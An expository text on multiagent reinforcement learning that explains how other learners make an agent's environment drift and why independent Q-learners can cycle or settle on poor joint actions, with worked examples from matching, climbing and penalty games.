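As long as $q$ stays at 0.9 and a new episode starts whenever the game ends, Q-learning converges to the left-hand column. Player 1 doesn't need to see the coin or know that player 2 exists. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) says that single-agent algorithms suffice when the opponents are not learning. If player 2 then moves to $q = 0.1$, both entries in player 1's table are wrong, and following the table means choosing the worse action.

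When the other players keep learning, player $i$ faces a sequence of MDPs. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) treats each episode as a separate MDP, because its players change policies only between episodes. The game's probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ stay the same throughout, and only the weights in the average change. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe that an experimenter can control the pace of this change, because each agent's environment is steadier when the others collect more or longer episodes between updates.

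Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's return can change even if its own policy doesn't. It doesn't always change, though. In the matching game, player 1 earns 2/3 by flipping a fair coin, whatever the value of $q$.

Player $i$'s own learning doesn't change the induced MDP, because $\pi_{-i}$ doesn't include player $i$'s policy. It does change which states player $i$ visits, and it changes the learning target for algorithms such as SARSA that estimate the value of the policy in use. These effects also occur in single-agent learning.

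### How far the environment can move

An agent can sometimes learn in an environment that drifts. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) say in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that past experience becomes irrelevant only when the changes are extreme. The usefulness of old experience therefore depends on how much the induced MDP has changed since the agent collected it.

We can measure a change in player $j$'s policy at state $s$ by adding up the absolute changes in its action probabilities:

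$$\|\pi_j'(\cdot|s) - \pi_j(\cdot|s)\|_1 = \sum_{a_j} |\pi_j'(a_j|s) - \pi_j(a_j|s)|$$

This lies between 0 and 2. Moving one percentage point of probability from one action to another counts as 0.02, because one probability falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01.

When the other agents change their policies, the transition probabilities one agent faces change, in total absolute difference, by at most the sum of the others' policy changes. Erez and colleagues prove this for any number of players, and Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) prove it for two in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*.

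For a fixed state and action of player $i$, the change in the transition probabilities is a sum over the others' joint actions $a_{-i}$. Each term is the change in the probability of $a_{-i}$ multiplied by a distribution over next states. That distribution sums to 1, so spreading the change over next states can't make it larger, and changes of opposite sign may cancel. The total absolute change in the transition probabilities is therefore at most the total absolute change in the others' joint action probabilities.

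It remains to bound the joint movement by the individual ones. With two other players, whose action probabilities change from $p_1, p_2$ to $p_1', p_2'$, we can change one policy at a time:

$$p_1'p_2' - p_1p_2 = p_1'(p_2' - p_2) + (p_1' - p_1)p_2$$

Summing absolute values over both players' actions gives at most $\|p_2' - p_2\|_1 + \|p_1' - p_1\|_1$, since $p_1'$ and $p_2$ each sum to 1. Repeating the step extends the bound to any number of players. The argument assumes that the other players randomise independently.

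In the matching game the bound holds with equality. When $q$ goes from 0.9 to 0.1, player 2's policy changes by 1.6. If player 1 shows heads, the chance of continuing falls by 0.8 and the chance of ending rises by 0.8, so the transition probabilities also change by a total of 1.6.

Small changes by many players add up. Suppose nine other players always choose action A, and each then moves one percentage point of probability to action B. The bound is $9 \times 0.02 = 0.18$. If the next state depends on whether all nine choose A, the probability that they all do falls from 1 to $0.99^9 \approx 0.914$, and the transition probabilities move by 0.173.

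**Values.** Now suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that player $i$ keeps a fixed policy. Let $d$ be the sum of the others' policy changes in the state where that sum is largest, and let $V$ and $V'$ be the values of player $i$'s policy before and after the change. Then

$$|V'(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{d}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in every state. To prove it, let $g(a_{-i})$ be what player $i$ expects to earn from state $s$ if the others choose $a_{-i}$ now and follow their old policies afterwards. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, $g$ lies between 0 and $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The two values differ because the others choose differently now and because they will choose differently later:

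$$V'(s) - V(s) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \left[\pi_{-i}'(a_{-i}|s) - \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\right] g(a_{-i}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V'(s') - V(s')\right]$$

where the expectation is over next states under the new policies. In the first term, the others shift at most $d/2$ of probability from some joint actions to others. The values of $g$ differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the shift changes the average by at most $d/(2(1-\gamma))$. If $D$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $V'$ in any state, the second term is at most $\gamma D$. So $D \le d/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

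The square in the denominator makes a large difference to patient agents. Take the matching game with $\gamma = 0.99$ instead of 1/2, and a player 1 who always shows heads:

| Player 2's chance of heads | Player 1's value | Loss | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 0.999 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 100 |

When player 2 shifts its policy by one percentage point, player 1's value halves, because a single mismatch ends a game that would otherwise have kept giving rewards for a long time. The loss is close to the bound for small shifts, so no better general bound of this form exists. The bound rules nothing out once $d$ reaches $2(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.02 in this example, because values always lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

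With a finite horizon, $H^2$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Combining two lemmas from Erez and colleagues shows that the value of a fixed policy changes by at most $(H + H^2)d$.

A best response can change abruptly even when values barely move. If $q$ goes from 0.51 to 0.49 in the original matching game, the best action flips from heads to tails. An agent that keeps showing heads loses little, earning 0.649 instead of the 0.685 it would get by always showing tails. In general, a policy that was optimal before the change falls short of the new optimum by at most twice the value bound, $d/(1-\gamma)^2$. A learner's table can thus recommend the wrong action after a tiny change, but the loss stays small until the changes accumulate.

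In practice the players usually all update at once. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) shows that the interaction between two players' changes is second-order, meaning it scales with the product of their sizes. In the matching game, the value is 2/3 when both players toss fair coins, and it stays there if only one of them moves to 51% heads. If both do, it rises by about 0.0004. If both move to 60% heads, it rises by 0.036, a hundred times as much for ten times the change. So when everyone takes small steps, a player that estimates the gain from its own step as if the others kept their policies fixed makes only a small error.

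When the others change their policies, they also change which states a player reaches. A player 1 who always shows heads is still playing in the fifth round with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ when $q = 0.9$, and with probability 0.0001 when $q = 0.1$. Yorulmaz and colleagues regard this as a central obstacle to extending the regret theorem for matrix games to stochastic games. To work out what a different policy would have earned, a player has to know how often that policy would have reached each state. This depends on the others' policies, which keep changing and which the player can't see.

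How much this matters depends on the game. Radanovic and colleagues define an agent's influence as the largest ratio of the change in the transition probabilities to the change in the agent's policy that caused it. This influence is 1 for player 2 in the matching game, and 0 for an agent whose actions affect the others' rewards but never the next state. When all the other agents have zero influence, the induced transitions stay fixed and only the rewards change.

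### Drift and memory are different problems

An environment is stationary if its probabilities don't change over time, and Markov if the current state and action predict what happens next as well as the full history does. An environment can have one property without the other, and the remedies for lacking them differ. Authors often treat the two as the same, though. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe the Markov property as "denoting a stationary environment", and Kim and colleagues (2021) write that changing policies make the Markov property invalid.

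Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability 0.9 for the first thousand episodes and 0.1 from then on, whatever player 1 does. The induced MDP changes, so the environment is non-stationary. It is still Markov in the sense that the results of earlier rounds don't help someone who knows this schedule predict the next one. Adding the episode number to the state would make the environment formally stationary, but it would not help a learner. Each episode number occurs only once, unlike the step number in a finite-horizon game, so Q-learning could never revisit an entry in its table. Discarding old data does help here.

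Now suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin in the first round of each episode and afterwards shows whatever player 1 showed in the round before. The rule never changes, but player 1 now needs to know its own last action as well as the current state. If it showed heads last time, heads will match, and if it showed tails, heads will miss. Discarding old data doesn't help, and neither does keeping more of it if the table has only one row for $s$. With random exploration, both actions match half the time, and both entries settle at 2/3. Once player 1's last action becomes part of the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again. The optimal policy is to repeat the first action forever, which is worth 1 from the start of an episode and 2 after the first match.

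The distinction is less clear if player 2 changes policy at a random, unannounced moment. Player 1's recent results are then evidence about whether the change has happened, so the history does help with prediction, and the environment is both non-Markov and drifting.

*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which learning agents make the environment non-Markov for an agent that does not communicate with them. The conditions rely on two concepts. Learning paths are divergent when different histories leave another agent with different policies, and the effects of that agent's actions are observable when they change what the non-communicating agent experiences.

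As an example of both, suppose player 2 starts at $q = 0.5$ and adjusts after every episode. If player 1 showed heads in the last round, player 2 lowers $q$ by 0.1, and if player 1 showed tails, player 2 raises it by 0.1, keeping $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9. This makes sense for player 2, who pays for every match. After three episodes in which player 1 showed only heads, $q$ is 0.2, and after three in which player 1 showed only tails, it is 0.8. The fourth episode starts in the same state $s$ either way, but showing heads keeps player 1 in the game with probability 0.2 after the heads episodes and 0.8 after the tails episodes. The history therefore contains information that the state does not.

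Both conditions are necessary. If player 2's policy ended up the same after every history, the history would carry no information about that policy. If player 2's action had no effect on the reward or the next state, player 1's environment would remain an MDP whatever player 2 learned.

### What counts as the state

A learner resembles the copying player, except that it remembers a policy rather than an action. Adding the last action to the state turned the copying player's game into an MDP, and adding the learner's policy does the same here. In the example, player 1 faces fixed rules if the state includes $q$, because heads matches with probability $q$, and $q$ moves by 0.1 in a known direction when the episode ends.

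In their 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues apply this idea to any number of learners. They assume that each agent's update rule uses only its current parameters and the experience it has gathered since the last update. The next list of policies then depends on the present list and not on how the agents arrived at it, so the successive joint policies form a Markov chain. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put the game state and the parameters into a single process, which they call an active Markov game. If $\theta$ lists all the learners' parameters and $U$ is their combined update rule, one step is

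$$\Pr(s',\theta'|s,\theta) = \sum_a \pi(a|s;\theta)\,P(s'|s,a)\,U(\theta'|\theta,s,a,r,s')$$

The agents choose actions according to their current parameters, the game moves to the next state, and each agent updates from what has just happened. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the date. **The process over game states and learners' parameters has fixed rules, even though each agent's own environment drifts.**

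The parameters must include everything that an update uses. These include the visit counts for a Q-learner with step size $1/n$, and all the stored experience for a neural-network agent that trains on past experience. If a programmer changes the learning rate halfway through training, the rules of the process change too, unless the process includes the programmer's behaviour.

Policies may never settle, even when the rules for updating them are fixed. Kim, Riemer and colleagues describe the long run by a distribution over states and policies that repeats every $k$ steps. At $k = 1$ the distribution has stopped changing. The best-response cycle in matching pennies, with the players taking turns to switch, has $k = 4$. An infinite $k$ covers learning that never repeats. They prove that there is only one such distribution if a little random noise in the updates can take every agent from any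 policy to any other and the noise then fades away. This assumption about the noise is a strong idealisation. For instance, a process that includes visit counts never returns to an earlier point, because the counts only go up.

An agent can rarely solve the larger process directly. If an opponent chooses between two actions in each of ten states, with probabilities that move in steps of 0.1 between 0.1 and 0.9, it has $9^{10}$ possible policies, or about 3.5 billion. A neural network can represent vastly more. An agent usually can't see the others' parameters either, so the process is only partially observable to it, and it must guess the hidden part from history. The construction is more useful for understanding where the drift comes from.

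### Drift from learners and drift from outside

An agent's environment can also drift for reasons unconnected with the agent. A machine may be more likely to break in hot weather, and the operator has no effect on the weather. Other agents can also change independently of the agent. In a 2018 experiment that Kim and colleagues criticise in their 2021 paper, Maruan Al-Shedivat and colleagues had an agent compete against an opponent that had trained beforehand by playing against itself. For each new match, they loaded a version of the opponent with one more step of that training. The opponent kept improving, but the agent couldn't influence how.

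When the others learn from their encounters with the agent, the agent's behaviour influences how their policies drift. If player 1 always shows heads against the earlier player 2, who adjusts $q$ by 0.1 per episode, $q$ falls to 0.1 within four episodes, and each later episode is worth only 0.11 to player 1. If player 1 instead alternates, showing heads throughout one episode and tails throughout the next, $q$ alternates between 0.5 and 0.4, and player 1 earns 0.76 per episode on average, compared with 0.67 from tossing a fair coin.

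Regret can mislead here because it holds the others' moves fixed. Over 20 episodes, a player 1 who always shows heads expects to earn about 3.4 in total. Always showing tails against the same sequence of values of $q$ would have earned about 30, so the regret is large. But a player 1 who had actually shown tails every time would have pushed $q$ up instead of down, and would also have earned about 3.4. The comparison would have been correct if the drift in $q$ had not depended on player 1's moves. Radanovic and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their setting, where a person gets used to an AI system such as a car's autopilot. They add a condition on the game under which low regret still implies a good joint result.

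An agent can also do worse by ignoring its influence on how the others learn. Kim and colleagues' 2021 paper has an example based on a game without states. The agent chooses a number $x$ and the opponent a number $y$, and the agent's payoff is $xy$ while the opponent's is $-xy$. Each then takes one gradient step, which changes its number in the direction that raises its own payoff, and only the payoff after that step counts. If $y$ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, the opponent moves to $1 - 0.1x$ and the agent to $x + 0.1$. An agent that takes the opponent's new number as given will keep raising $x$ as long as that number is positive. It stops at $x = 10$, where the opponent moves to 0 and the payoff is 0. An agent that accounts for its effect on the opponent stops at $x = 4.95$ and earns 2.55. In the paper's runs, with random starting points for the opponent, the agent that ignored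 its influence got worse as training went on.

An agent can use this influence to exploit the others' learning or to make its own learning easier. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) proposes training an agent to keep its partner's strategy steady, so that the agent's own problem stays nearly fixed. The alternating player 1 has roughly this effect on player 2. While player 1 alternates, $q$ stays within 0.1 of its starting point, but if player 1 always shows heads, $q$ moves all the way to 0.1.

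## Why independent Q-learners can fail to settle, or settle badly

In the examples so far, player 2 followed a schedule or a simple rule. Now suppose both players run Q-learning and each treats the other as part of its environment. They are then independent learners, meaning that each learns only from the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Ming Tan compared independent and cooperating learners in 1993. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners, which also observe the other agents' actions.

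Independent learning needs little memory. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that seven agents with six actions each need only 42 Q-values per state between them, while a table of joint actions needs $6^7$, or 279,936. But the Q-learning convergence theorem does not cover these agents. Some groups never stop changing their policies, and others settle on a joint policy far worse than the best one.

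### The step that fails

Each Q-learning update combines one step of the Bellman equation with noise that averages to zero. For independent learner $i$ at time $t$, the Bellman step is

$$(T_tQ)(s,a_i) = R_{i,t}(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{i,t}(s'|s,a_i)\,\max_b Q(s',b)$$

where $R_{i,t}$ and $P_{i,t}$ are the rewards and transition probabilities of the induced MDP at that moment. Most of the convergence argument survives. The noise still averages to zero, and $T_t$ still moves any table closer to its own solution, $Q^*_t$. But after the other agents change their policies, the next update moves the table towards a different solution.

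To see what this does to the error, ignore the noise and suppose that the agent updates every entry at once with step size $\alpha$. The largest error in the table, $e_t$, then satisfies

$$e_{t+1} \le \left(1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)\right)e_t + \max_{s,a_i}\left|Q^*_{t+1}(s,a_i) - Q^*_t(s,a_i)\right|$$

In an MDP the last term is zero, so the error shrinks by a constant factor at every step and goes to zero. When other agents are learning, the last term adds new error at every step. If the solution moves by $d$ at each step, the bound levels off at $d/(\alpha(1-\gamma))$. The stored experience that many neural-network agents train on also goes out of date as the other agents learn.

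### How closely an estimate can follow

The trade-off can be seen when an agent estimates a single number. Suppose its estimate $x$ tracks a mean $m$ that rises by $d$ per update. Each update moves $x$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new sample with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$.

The lag is the average distance by which $x$ trails $m$. Each update removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the lag and the drift adds $d$, so the two balance when the lag is $d/\alpha$.

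The samples also make $x$ fluctuate. If $v$ is the variance of $x$, it settles where $v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2 s^2$, so $v = \alpha s^2/(2-\alpha)$. For small $\alpha$, the standard deviation of $x$ is about $s\sqrt{\alpha/2}$. With $d = 0.001$ and $s = 1$:

| Step size | Lag | Noise | Typical total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
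| 0.001 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A large step size follows the moving target closely but makes the estimate noisier, while a small one reduces the noise but lags behind the target. The best step size here is about 0.016, which still leaves an error of about 0.11. If the target were fixed, the agent could make the error arbitrarily small by reducing the step size.

The step sizes that guarantee convergence in an MDP do especially badly. With a step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th update, $x$ is the average of all samples so far, so it trails the target by about $dn/2$. After 10,000 updates the lag is 5 and still growing.

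The lag is also larger for actions that the agent rarely takes. If the target moves by $\delta$ per step of play and the agent takes the action on a fraction $p$ of the steps, the lag is $\delta/(\alpha p)$. An agent with two actions and 5% exploration takes the lower-valued action on 2.5% of steps, so that action's estimate lags 39 times as far behind as the other's.

An ε-greedy opponent's policy changes in jumps rather than at a constant rate. It depends only on which action has the largest Q-value in each state, so it stays the same until a different action takes the lead in some state. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) uses this to describe two Q-learners that remember one round of play. At a fixed exploration rate, each has only 16 possible strategies and faces a stationary environment until the other's strategy changes.

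### The best-response cycle

In the matching game, player 1 wants the two sides to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If each player shows the side with the larger entry in its table, apart from occasional exploration, the pair goes round the same best-response cycle as in matching pennies:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | Player 2 is paying every round and learns to show tails |
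| heads | tails | Player 1 earns nothing and learns to show tails |
| tails | tails | Player 2 is paying every round and learns to show heads |
| tails | heads | Player 1 earns nothing and learns to show heads |

Suppose player 1's step size is 0.1, and its table has settled while player 2 showed heads, with entries of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. When player 2 switches to tails, each episode in which player 1 plays heads ends at once with no reward and lowers the heads entry by 10%. The tails entry doesn't change until player 1 explores. After 28 losing episodes the heads entry is down to 0.105, and a single exploratory tails would lift the tails entry just above it. By then the greedy action has been wrong 28 times. Player 2 goes through something similar after player 1 switches.

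Other learning rules can cycle too. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes Shapley's 1964 proof that fictitious play doesn't converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Until then, many researchers had assumed that learning was the natural justification for equilibrium play.

### When the cycle dies out

Exploration can make the cycle shrink. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) analyzes how two independent Q-learners behave in every kind of single-state game with two actions per player. The analysis assumes infinitely small learning steps, which turn the random updates into smooth equations.

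In matching pennies, the two players' greedy actions go round the payoff table as above. Each time round, exploration brings each player's two Q-table entries slightly closer together, so the cycle slowly closes in on the mixed equilibrium. Each player's entries end up tied, and its greedy action keeps switching, so it plays each action half of the time without ever randomizing its greedy choice. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds similar behaviour in the donation game, where each player can pay a cost to give the other a benefit. Along part of the boundary where the two entries are equal, cooperation is the greedy action for a definite fraction of the time, and the entries stay equal as they change.

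In other games, the result depends on whether some non-equilibrium outcome gives both players a higher payoff than the worst equilibrium does.

| Example game | Equilibria | Better outcome for both? | Independent Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | one mixed | no | converge to it, slowly |
| Spoiled Child | one mixed | yes | never converge |
| Bach or Stravinsky | two pure, one mixed | no | converge to a pure one |
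| Chicken | two pure, one mixed | yes | depends on the starting values |
| Deadlock | one pure | no | converge to it |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | one pure | yes | depends on the starting values |

In the game Spoiled Child, a parent spoils or punishes and a child behaves or misbehaves. Spoiling a well-behaved child gives the parent 1 and the child 2, while the mixed equilibrium gives them 2/3 and 3/2. As the players' Q-values fall towards the equilibrium values, spoiling and behaving start to look better, and both players switch to them. But a spoiled child gets 3 by misbehaving, so the parent then does better by punishing, and the Q-values start to fall again.

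Independent Q-learners can return to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, whatever the other does. A player who stops cooperating also stops updating its Q-value for cooperation, apart from rare exploration, so that value stays high from when both players cooperated. As both defect, their Q-values for defection fall until cooperation looks attractive again. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection (the equilibrium), and 4 and 0 when only one defects, Wunder and colleagues found a chaotic pattern in which the players averaged 2.75 and 2.45.

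They also found that as exploration falls towards zero, players who haven't converged to the equilibrium spend nearly all their time cooperating. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds nearly the opposite for learners whose updates stay random. As exploration vanishes, the long-run probability of any joint action other than the strict Nash equilibrium (where any player who deviates alone does worse) goes to zero. The paper therefore treats cooperation in simulations as a short-run effect.

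Temporary behaviour can last a very long time. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) ran two Q-learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5. In one run, the players seemed to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million steps before their policies began to oscillate permanently. If the run had stopped after one million steps, the players would have appeared to be in equilibrium.

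Their agents choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, with temperature $T = 1$, and learn with a step size of 0.01. At the only resting point, each player cooperates 22.7% of the time, and all starting policies converge to it when the discount factor is below about 0.75. At 0.8, any difference between the two players' starting policies leads to oscillation.

The discount factor matters, even though the game has only one state and no action affects the future, because the entries in a player's table update at different rates. When the table is accurate, each entry is the action's expected reward plus $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the best action's expected reward. At $\gamma = 0.8$ this second term is four times that reward. It is the same for both actions, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them. But it changes whenever the opponent's policy changes, and the entry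 for the action a player takes often catches up long before the other one does.

Suppose both players mostly defect and player 2 starts to cooperate more. Player 1's Q-value for defection rises quickly, while its Q-value for cooperation lags behind, so player 1 nearly stops cooperating. That reduces player 2's rewards and narrows the gap between player 2's Q-values, so player 2 cooperates even more. Later the players swap roles.

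Goll and colleagues compare this with a model in which agents hold their policies fixed for a large batch of interactions, then update all their Q-values together. In that model the policies settle within a few hundred steps. Dividing the step size by the probability of the chosen action has much the same effect. Ozdaglar and colleagues state a theorem by David Leslie and Edmund Collins that learners using this adjustment converge in some repeated games. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a batch learner in one class of stochastic games.

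Adding states can make the policies move in more complicated ways. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study a matching pennies game with two states. The players' roles are reversed in the second state, and the state changes whenever player 1 shows heads. The agents are actor-critics, which estimate Q-values and gradually shift their policies towards the better actions. Without exploration, the policies in each state follow closed loops when $\gamma = 0$ but become chaotic when $\gamma = 0.95$, and starting policies that differ by 0.001 then end up far apart.

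Geng and colleagues prove that, without exploration, independent Q-learners in any stochastic game can't be drawn to an equilibrium where every action has positive probability. They consider a region of starting policies. Learning may stretch the region in one direction and squeeze it in another, but a weighted version of its volume stays constant, so the region can't shrink to a point. With a bonus for random play, the weighted volume no longer stays constant. All ten of their runs with a small bonus at $\gamma = 0.95$ converged to policies that choose between two actions with equal probability.

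Exploration does not reliably make learners converge. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) found that exploration by one of two players was enough for convergence in rock-paper-scissors, but that exploration by several players didn't lead to a single equilibrium in another game. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) notes that cycles and chaos become more likely as the number of agents grows, but shows that many agents in a random network can converge reliably if there are few enough links between them.

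### Settling on the wrong joint action

Players with opposed interests have a reason to chase each other. Agents that share a reward don't, and Claus and Boutilier argue, with an informal proof, that independent learners in a repeated game with a shared reward almost surely reach an equilibrium. The step sizes must shrink at the usual rate, the agents must keep trying every action, and exploration must fade out. But the equilibrium may be a poor one. Their climbing game shows why. Both agents receive the payoff in the table:

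| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), but early in learning each agent's partner chooses almost at random. With a partner that picks each action a third of the time, agent 1 averages $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 = -6.33$ for a, $-5.67$ for b and $1.67$ for c. It therefore learns to choose c, and so does agent 2, whose averages are $-6.33$, $-7.67$ and $3.67$.

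The learners don't stay at (c, c), because it isn't an equilibrium. Agent 1 eventually finds that b earns 6 against c, and agent 2 then finds that b earns 7 against b. At (b, b), neither agent can gain by switching alone. An agent that tries a gets −30, so the pair never reaches the payoff of 11. If agent 2 split its remaining choices evenly between b and c, it would have to choose a more than 61% of the time before a became agent 1's best action.

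Even this partial climb can be slow. Claus and Boutilier point out that exploration and the step size both keep shrinking, so later moves along the path can take longer than earlier ones.

Matignon and colleagues say that one equilibrium shadows another when an agent deviating alone from the second can get a lower payoff than any agent would get by deviating alone from the first. They apply the same definition to joint actions that aren't equilibria. In the climbing game, for example, (c, c) shadows both equilibria.

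The penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, adds a second difficulty:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

When $k$ is below 10, there are two best joint actions, and the agents have to agree on one. When $k$ is below −8, the safe action b also looks better against a random partner, because a and c then average less than b's 2/3.

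### Other agents' exploration

Fading exploration helps agents to settle, but while it lasts each agent's experiments are noise to the others. If $n$ agents each explore with probability $\varepsilon$, someone explores with probability

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ten agents each explore independently 5% of the time, at least one of them explores on about 40% of steps. To bring that down to 10%, each agent would have to explore only about 1% of the time, and learning about untried actions would take about five times as long.

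This noise can undo a good policy. Suppose the agents in the climbing game have settled on (a, a), and agent 1's entry for a is 11. If agent 2 explores b, agent 1 receives −30. With a step size of 0.1, its entry falls to 6.9. A second penalty brings it to 3.2, and a third to −0.1, which is below the entry of 0 for c. Agent 1 then switches to c, and agent 2 starts to receive bad payoffs while still playing a. With a step size of 0.5, one penalty is enough to make agent 1 switch.

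Two agents exploring at 5% will hardly ever produce three penalties in a row. In a similar game with ten agents, where one explorer choosing b is enough to trigger the penalty, at least one of the other nine triggers it on about 14% of steps, and an agent meets three penalties in a row about once every 400 steps. Matignon and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the step size with the whole group's exploration in mind. In their experience, a step size of 0.1 works well when at least one agent explores on about 10% of steps.

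### Learners that play down bad results

In a game with a shared reward, an agent may receive a low payoff only because a partner chose badly or was exploring, so several variants of Q-learning give low payoffs less weight.

Distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000, ignores them altogether. An entry changes only when the new target is higher:

$$Q(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left\{Q(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right\}$$

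Each agent thus learns the highest reward its action can give if the others choose their actions well. In the climbing game, the entries become 11 for a, 7 for b and at most 6 for c, and both agents choose a. To handle ties such as those in the penalty game, each agent also follows a second rule, changing its chosen action only if another action has a strictly higher entry. If (a, a) is the first to give a reward of 10, both agents switch to a at the same time and keep it when they later find that (c, c) also gives 10. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds an optimal joint policy in cooperative games without randomness.

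If rewards are random, however, the maximum records the luckiest draw. One version of the climbing game gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability at (b, b), instead of 7. The agents store 14, which is more than the 11 at (a, a), so they choose b.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise. It uses a step size $\alpha$ when the new target is above the current entry, and a smaller one, $\beta$, when it is below. We can work out the entry at which expected rises and falls balance. For agent 1 against a random partner in the ordinary climbing game, with $\alpha = 0.1$:

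| Action | Plain average | Hysteretic, $\beta = 0.05$ | Hysteretic, $\beta = 0.01$ | Best payoff seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | −1.6 | 6.7 | 11 |
| b | −5.67 | −0.8 | 4.8 | 7 |
| c | 1.67 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5 |

With $\beta = 0.05$ the agent still prefers c, but with $\beta = 0.01$ it prefers a. When both agents play b and the payoff is 14 or 0, the Q-value of b balances at 9.3 if $\beta = 0.05$ and at 12.7 if $\beta = 0.01$. The second value is above the payoff of 11 for (a, a). So the more optimistic setting, which finds the best joint action when payoffs are fixed, can overrate the wrong one when they are random.

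The third variant tries to tell the two kinds of bad result apart. In 2002 Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko proposed FMQ, short for frequency maximum Q-value, and Matignon and colleagues later developed a sturdier version, recursive FMQ. For each action the agent keeps an ordinary average $Q$, the highest payoff so far $Q_{\max}$, and an estimate $F$ of how often the action earns that highest payoff. It ranks actions by

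$$E = (1-F)\,Q + F\,Q_{\max}$$

Once the agents coordinate on (a, a) in the quiet game, $F$ approaches 1 and the agent is fully optimistic. At the noisy (b, b), $F$ is about one half, so $E = 0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 14 = 10.5$, just below 11. The method works only in games with a single state, which is a serious limitation.

### How the variants compare

Matignon and colleagues ran these learners on the same set of games, with plain independent Q-learning, which they call decentralised Q-learning, as the baseline. They also tested WoLF, a learner that changes its policy faster when it is losing. After each trial they checked whether the joint action with the highest entries was the best one.

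For larger groups they devised a penalty game with three actions. If at least half of the agents choose a and the rest c, everyone gets 10. If fewer than half choose a and the rest c, everyone gets −100. If at least half choose b and the rest c, everyone gets 2. Everyone gets 0 for any other combination. In the noisy version, the payoff of 2 becomes 12 or 6 with equal probability. Trials lasted from 10,000 plays with two agents to 80,000 with five.

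They also used Boutilier's game, which has several states. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe state with a reward of 7 or to a state where the two agents reach the best outcome if they pick the same action and receive a penalty if they don't. In the noisy version, the safe state's reward is 14 or 0 with equal probability.

The table gives the percentage of trials that ended at the optimum, out of 200 trials for Boutilier's game and 500 for the others. A dash marks a combination that was not run.

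| Game | Decentralised | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, $k = -100$ | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing game | 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing game, noisy at (b, b) | – | 7 | 82 | 100 |
| Climbing game, noisy everywhere | – | – | 0 | 58 |
| Noisy penalty game, 2 agents | 100 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Noisy penalty game, 3 agents | 98 | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| Noisy penalty game, 4 agents | 6 | 0 | 14 | 92 |
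| Noisy penalty game, 5 agents | 10 | 0 | 56 | 94 |
| Boutilier's game, penalty −100 | 6 | 100 | 100 | – |
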